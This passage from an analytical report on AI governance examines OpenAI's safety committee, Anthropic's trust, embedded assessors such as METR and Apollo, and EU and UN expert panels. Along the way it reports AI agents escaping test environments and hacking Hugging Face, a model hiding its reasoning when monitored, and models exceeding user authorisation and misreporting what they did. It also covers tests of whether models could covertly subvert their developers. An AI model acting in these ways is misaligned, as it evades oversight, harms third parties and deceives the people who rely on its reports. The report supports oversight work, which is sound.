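The committee's powers gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26 per cent in a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.) State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. It made promises in a memorandum of understanding with the California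 Attorney General's Office (2025).

Under the memorandum, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, the committee could hold back a model that scores below the threshold for dangerous hacking skills if testers keep finding that it misreports what it has done.

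The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. That contract is not public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, says the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

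Another term requires the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The board "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", a restriction that would be very unusual for an ordinary company. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most work) benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

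The rule is hard to enforce, however, because a director can believe that commercial success serves the mission. If OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals to benefit humanity, then releasing a profitable model early also serves the mission. A court would need to find that the director was really thinking about the share price.

Somebody also has to decide which issues concern safety and security. Some cases are clear, such as pricing, which does not, or a test for help with biological weapons, which does. But a deadline that leaves testers one week instead of four could be classified either way. If managers treat it as a scheduling matter, the directors may weigh the shareholders' interests and the committee may never see it. In its September report, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the wording that determines which issues count as safety and security.

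### One chair and two boards

The committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company, so at least one member has no duty to shareholders. Kolter may attend all the company's board and committee meetings. He receives everything the company's board regularly gets, and anything else it receives on AI safety. This access is broad, but its value depends on what managers tell the company's board. In 2022, by Toner's account, managers did not tell OpenAI's directors about the release of ChatGPT, so a right to see the board's papers would not have helped.

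In October 2025, Kolter was the only director who sat only on the Foundation's board. All the others, including the other three members of his committee, sat on both boards. The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year and annual training for directors who serve on both boards.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Not For Private Gain's 2025 analysis found two weaknesses in this power. A Foundation board made up of the company's own directors is unlikely to dismiss them. The company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

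The second weakness seems less serious than the first. If the Foundation's 26 per cent of the shares count like any others and it votes against removing a director, the other shareholders would need about 90 per cent of their own votes to remove that director, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. But shareholders do not need to remove directors who already share their view of the company's interests.

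CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics feared the company could end up making the decisions even though the Foundation nominally controls it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, interpreted the deal's terms as giving the safety committee a "pretty active role". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, said the commitments could be very significant or "just be the words on paper".

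### Two formal requests for delay

When O'Brien asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, he declined to say because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer six months later, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and he said nobody had pushed back.

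Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has practical authority. He was under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, lists OpenAI as compliant with the promise that the committee can halt releases. But he was describing his own committee in a trial where OpenAI was a defendant, so he had reason to present the committee as effective.

The testimony does not include the names of the two models, the length of the delays, the committee's concerns, or the changes made before release, so we cannot judge from it how much authority the committee has. Two months spent fixing a fault that management had been willing to accept would be much stronger evidence of authority than a week's delay to finish a test that engineers already wanted. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for things they did not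 mind giving.

Informal delays, like the US surveillance court's changes to draft applications, may matter more than formal ones. If a committee says it isn't ready to decide, a developer with a launch date has a strong reason to run the missing test.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. It had rated Astra's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The committee could have halted the launch under the memorandum, so it either approved Astra or chose not to stop it.

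There were serious arguments for holding Astra back. Six days after the launch, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI itself had described the model as "less monitorable" and had reported signs that it hid its reasoning when it detected monitoring. But a release can be reasonable despite such a finding if the company limits who may use the model and what it will do for them. The launch alone does not show whether the committee demanded such limits or accepted those that management proposed.

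The committee also had little written guidance for a model at this level. In the framework, OpenAI set out no safeguards for models with critical capabilities but promised to update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given Astra the critical label without making the update, though the company had announced in August that one was coming. The framework dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's right to halt a release. A committee that may go beyond the thresholds doesn't strictly need them, but members who want to refuse a valuable model are in a stronger position if they can cite a rule that the company wrote before it had a stake in the decision.

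Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. The article does not mention the committee.

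A company stopped GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, and a member of management explained why. The committee may have insisted on this, or managers may have decided by themselves, perhaps because they expected the committee to refuse or because they feared another scandal in a bad year. If they stopped it because they expected a refusal, the committee had practical authority over the model without doing anything. Drafts of the safety team's advice from before and after the committee first saw the test results would help show which explanation is right.

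### When did the committee learn of the incidents?

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents repeatedly escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The most serious case was in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Blumenthal asked Altman to say by 24 September when the committee learned of these breaches, and whether the board or the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures or had any part in the decisions that led up to the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

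The power to stop a release was of little use here, because the agents escaped from tests of models that OpenAI had not yet released. The committee's formal remit also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and choosing how to confine a dangerous model during a test is surely a safety decision. But a laboratory makes such choices every day, and a handful of directors cannot approve each one, so they have to rely on managers to tell them when something is going wrong.

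Managers may not know about a problem either. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the committee could hardly have heard from the company any sooner. But if staff reported the earlier warning signs to the committee and it let the tests continue, its judgement failed, and the remedy would be different members. If nobody reported them, the committee had no chance to use its power over testing, and the remedy would be a rule on what staff have to report and how quickly.

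### Part-time members and no known staff

The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone there works full time on overseeing the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own.

These critics are not neutral. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the September report, is also listed as a lawyer for the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a case against OpenAI and several other AI companies. OpenAI had served Calvin, another signatory, with a subpoena at his home during the Musk lawsuit. Even without public evidence of it, the committee could be getting help from the company's own safety staff.

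Borrowed staff would be better than none, but they would be checking their colleagues' work, and their careers would depend on the company. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a committee without its own staff is likely to have a low E, the chance of learning enough to disagree for good reasons. It could still ask for more data, as Kolter says it has often done. It would be less able to notice that the data it got were misleading. (An embedded assessor, who works inside the company but for an outside body, might fill part of this gap.)

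The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. That board, which the committee belongs to, can therefore order the company to provide a team of testers. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

In the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the Foundation had its own staff for AI safety research. He answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. That inference may go too far, since the question was about research staff, but the answer suggests that the Foundation had no researchers to offer the committee.

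OpenAI describes the arrangement differently. The OpenAI Foundation says that it controls the company and that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". In the same statement, which announced an appointment, the Foundation also says that governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

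Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models.

Few people seem less likely than Christiano to rubber-stamp a release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years, but stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge the company by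 "externally verifiable behavior and results".

That is a fair test, and the committee currently makes it hard to apply. Outsiders can verify that Christiano is a member but cannot see how he votes, what he asks for or whether he gets it.

Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. The memorandum says, slightly oddly, that "at least one current NFP director" will serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" more naturally means that the person has to be a director when the deadline arrives, as Christiano was. If it meant somebody who was already a director in October 2025, an existing member would have had to leave the company's board, and a newcomer would not count.

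The appointment changes the balance of votes only slightly. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, now have no seat on the company's board. To dismiss one of the company's directors, they would need the votes of four colleagues who sit on both boards. They have a better chance of winning a vote on the committee, where they need to persuade only one of the other three members, if those three are still there and the committee decides by majority.

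OpenAI must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. It had not published the first one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026. The group asked that the report describe when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had and how it heard about the incidents. The memorandum does not require these details, so a report about medical research and free access to ChatGPT could comply without mentioning the committee.

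### California goes to court

By then OpenAI's critics wanted the state to act. The Economic Security Project, part of a coalition that monitors the restructuring, had urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement and check whether OpenAI was complying with it.

California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

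OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the case singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

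IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. One is under the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Neither is for breach of the memorandum, and the state could bring both against a company that had no safety committee and no agreement with the state.

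There are good practical reasons for this choice. The memorandum sends disputes to the same San Francisco court but sets no penalty for a breach. Its central promises are about who decides and what they may consider, so to prove a breach the state would have to show what directors knew and why they acted as they did. It is easier to prove that an agent entered somebody else's computer or that a public statement about safeguards was false.

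The civil penalties would be small for OpenAI. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The court order the state wants would matter far more, because a judge, whom OpenAI cannot dismiss or leave without staff, could then require safer testing.

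California's complaint against the Foundation supports its warning about the danger by quoting a sentence about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former employees of OpenAI. The whole sentence matches one in a statement about joining the board by Christiano, a member of the Foundation's safety committee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

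Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove some of its directors but cannot halt a release. The Trust has this power through a special class of shares. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it planned for the Trust to choose a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government.

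| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Can halt a release | Can elect and remove directors |
| Who chooses its members | The Foundation's board | The trustees |
| Overlap with the company's board | Most members sat on both boards in 2025 | The Trust is a separate body |
| Who can change its powers | The Foundation, after telling California's attorney general | The trustees and the company together, or a large enough majority of shareholders |
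| Known use | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays through questions | Elections of directors |

The shareholders' power to change the Trust is its most disputed feature. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but a supermajority of shareholders can alter the Trust or its powers without their consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an untested design and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not specify its size in the announcement. The Trust is fairly secure if founders and employees support it and hold enough votes to block a change, but if a few investment funds can reach the threshold together, the trustees may hesitate to provoke them. In 2024 the company's general counsel told *Time* that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, had no voting shares, so neither could take part in such a vote.

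The Trust elected Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither was known for work on AI safety, and an ordinary investor might have chosen either of them, so the Trust may have made little difference. But a director who has run a company for years may also find it easier to tell a chief executive that a model is not ready, and to persuade them that the company can withstand a delay.

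To stop a particular model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to overrule management, or replace them with directors who would. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and a senior safety officer judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, and the board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy. If the chief executive refused to give way, the board could dismiss him. The board would then depend on Anthropic's staff to stay, and on Amazon and Google, which supply much of the company's money and computing power, to keep supporting it under new management.

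## What can outside assessors and public expert panels do when a developer disagrees?

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it may not have the staff to find out when it should. Embedded assessors, who are outsiders working inside an AI company, may learn a great deal but can't halt anything. If the company rejects their findings, they can usually say so in public, within limits they agreed with the company beforehand. Public expert panels, such as those of the European Union and the United Nations, can criticise a company without its permission, but they see much less of its work.

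### METR moves into Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to bring outside evaluators into the companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access". That is a high standard, because an employee who wants to know why a team dropped a safety test can read the code, search old messages and ask the people who made the decision.

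Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

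METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

No other evaluator has these terms yet. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is on this tier, so Anthropic could in principle keep an unwelcome finding private. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

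Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot turn away its regulator's examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

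| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a wider study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
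| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

The scope of each agreement determines which disagreements can arise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Apollo will likewise assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News'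 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. These claims are important to test, but a team that notices something odd in another model may have no right to investigate it.

METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

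OpenAI also influences what the assessors hear from its staff. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well deter an engineer from complaining about her manager. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems with one another.

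OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo will have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps it, because Apollo cannot inspect information it has not received.

In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) AI companies have reasons to vet people who will see their secrets, including the worry that evaluators could take those secrets to rivals. But a company that vets its evaluators may also reject the people most likely to find fault with it.

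Money can create a conflict of interest too. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A firm that might sell itself to OpenAI has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic says its evaluators should have no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR keeps its team at Anthropic apart from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. AI companies and assessors recruit from the same small field, which creates a similar problem. A cooling-off rule would address it by barring assessors from taking a job at the company for a set time after an assessment.

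### If OpenAI rejects a finding

Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitoring would miss a model's attempt to disable a safeguard, and OpenAI disagrees. Apollo can still publish its conclusion. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, which may include the evidence for the conclusion, but can't ask for removals simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusion and readers' ability to assess it. The public might still have no way to tell who is right. A referee who could read the redacted evidence would help the public much more than a note that some of it is missing.

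Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

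The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and gossip can damage a company. But it works badly when the disputed fact is in a Slack conversation that Apollo cannot read. Access and publication rights therefore have to be judged together, because an assessor with little access will more often need the company to confirm what its staff have said.

Transluce is in a weaker position because it cannot publicly share results about internal-only models. If OpenAI dismissed such a finding, few people outside the two organisations would know.

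As OpenAI and the assessors describe them, none of the agreements lets an assessor hold back a model. A four-month assessment of GPT-6 Astra could also end after the model had been replaced, because OpenAI had planned to release a new version within two months. Its report could still lead to better safeguards for later models, but it would come too late to delay the release of the model assessed.

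### Is this "employee-like" access?

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say it is not. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said he watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

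OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

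The fired researchers are right about the promise, though they have their own grievance against OpenAI. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would struggle to do her job. OpenAI's point about standards is also less persuasive because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. The agreements may still produce valuable work. Even Nathan Calvin of Encode considers them reasonable collaborations if they are a first step.

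### What the July investigators could see

OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to a single week of the agents' activity, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Blumenthal repeated the complaint in his letter to Altman and asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested.

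The investigators' report largely confirms the complaint about scope. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI set an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. "A single week" therefore describes the transcripts they read better than the period OpenAI set.

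The topics OpenAI excluded from the investigation matter more than the number of days. The investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, how well its safeguards worked, or its plans to fix the problem. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should also include tracing misbehaviour back to training and assessing whether the planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

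OpenAI seems to have been fairly generous within the agreed scope. The investigators spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not take data from its systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them additional datasets several times. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They found no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts.

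The extra data made a large difference. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 from a simpler, broader search, for a total of about 1,300. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The investigators had no right to insist on returning. If OpenAI had not invited them back after the second visit, they would have based their report on less than a quarter of those transcripts.

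They had so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. They warned that its analysis was often unreliable and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

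OpenAI could also influence the report without asking for changes. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

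A separate test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer had stricter publication terms. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this.

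### What developers do with unwelcome advice

Assessors' reports sometimes change what a developer does, especially when they concern its methods. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, and made 17 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI had implemented five of the six that METR considered most urgent, but only three of the other 11.

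OpenAI accepted METR's urgent advice on how to test the models, but only partly followed its urgent recommendation to set clear criteria for classifying a model as high risk. OpenAI did not share its thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders could not check what result would have led it to call the models dangerous.

METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that included an assessment of the risks from automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic later let METR review the same section of its August report, and METR published that review on 5 November. Comparing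 the two reviews can help show whether criticism improved Anthropic's evidence, but not whether Anthropic made different decisions about its models.

An assessor can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research reports in *Scheming research* that it provided no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Such a refusal would stop a release only if the developer or the law required an assessment first.

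### An accord that no court can enforce

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

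An auditor and a board committee could help each other. The auditor can find things that managers have not told the directors, and the committee may have the formal power to act on them, which embedded assessors lack. Similarly, in many countries a company's financial auditor reports to a committee of directors and not just to the managers whose figures it checks.

But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that chose a lenient auditor or stopped the audits would risk criticism and perhaps the president's anger. If it stopped the audits but told the public they were continuing, it might also face a claim under existing law for misleading people, as OpenAI does in California over its safeguards.

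OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As thezvi notes, the company did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. A promise of independent assessment is easier to keep because it doesn't specify how much the assessor may see.

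Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. A developer covered by the law that stopped its audits after a dispute with the auditor would be breaking the law, not just a promise. That should make it easier for an auditor to publish an unwelcome finding without fear that the company will end all such work. However, if an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can pass. An adverse audit also does not itself block a release, so its effect depends on how regulators, courts or the company's directors respond.

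### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel that can alert the regulator to a dangerous model. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must have current scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Each expert must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone while doing the panel's work.

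Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the company. The panel can include information it gathered on its own initiative, and it does not need the company's consent.

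The AI Office does not have to act on an alert. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office must also tell the board about any resulting measures. The panel has only advisory power, but the body it advises can demand documents, test the model and appoint independent experts, including panel members, to help. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

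No qualified alert is publicly known. This is weak evidence about how active the panel is, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and Article 90 does not require the AI Office to publish alerts.

The panel could make embedded assessors more influential. If Apollo published a worrying conclusion about a model sold in Europe and OpenAI had redacted the evidence, the panel could cite the conclusion in an alert, and the Commission could demand the evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI might still dispute the finding, but the Commission would have seen the evidence and could impose a fine.

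### The UN panel that may not prescribe

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its mandate is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to produce an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can report that the evidence for a safeguard is weak, but it has no mandate to tell a company or government how to respond.

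The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American opposition matters because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in the United States.

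The UN panel was due to present its first report at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Developers cannot veto its reports, but it relies on existing research and cannot make them hand over data. For the most advanced models, much of that research comes from the developers or from assessors they have given access. If OpenAI removes evidence from an Apollo report, the panel cannot use that evidence unless it becomes public in some other way.

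## How do a panel's size, voting rule and mix of members change its decisions?

The UN's panel on AI has 40 members, the Oversight Board settles most cases in panels of five, and a small German criminal court has three judges. A larger panel has more chances to notice a mistake, but its decisions also depend on how many members must agree before it acts and whether they all tend to make the same mistakes.

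### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result on panel size is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, a group chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking the right option (competence) and that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely (independence). Under these conditions, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a panel of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, a panel of 11 about 75 per cent, and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent.

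If voters are more often wrong than right, the theorem implies that larger panels do worse. This can happen even when reviewers of AI seem very accurate. Suppose a system errs in 5 per cent of cases, and a reviewer approves every right decision but spots only 40 per cent of the wrong ones. She is right in 97 per cent of all cases. But three such reviewers voting by majority would catch only 35.2 per cent of the errors, and five would catch 31.7 per cent.

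Independence is harder to achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that it is in fundamental tension with competence. Voters usually become competent by studying good evidence, but if they all study the same evidence, they will all go wrong when it misleads. AI can make this worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult one authoritative source. They may then make the same mistakes without speaking to each other.

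### How many reviewers should have to object?

Suppose three reviewers check an AI system's decisions. Each spots a wrong decision with probability 0.6 and wrongly objects to a right one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The table shows how the panel performs under three rules for overriding the AI.

| Objections needed | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
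| Any one | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% |

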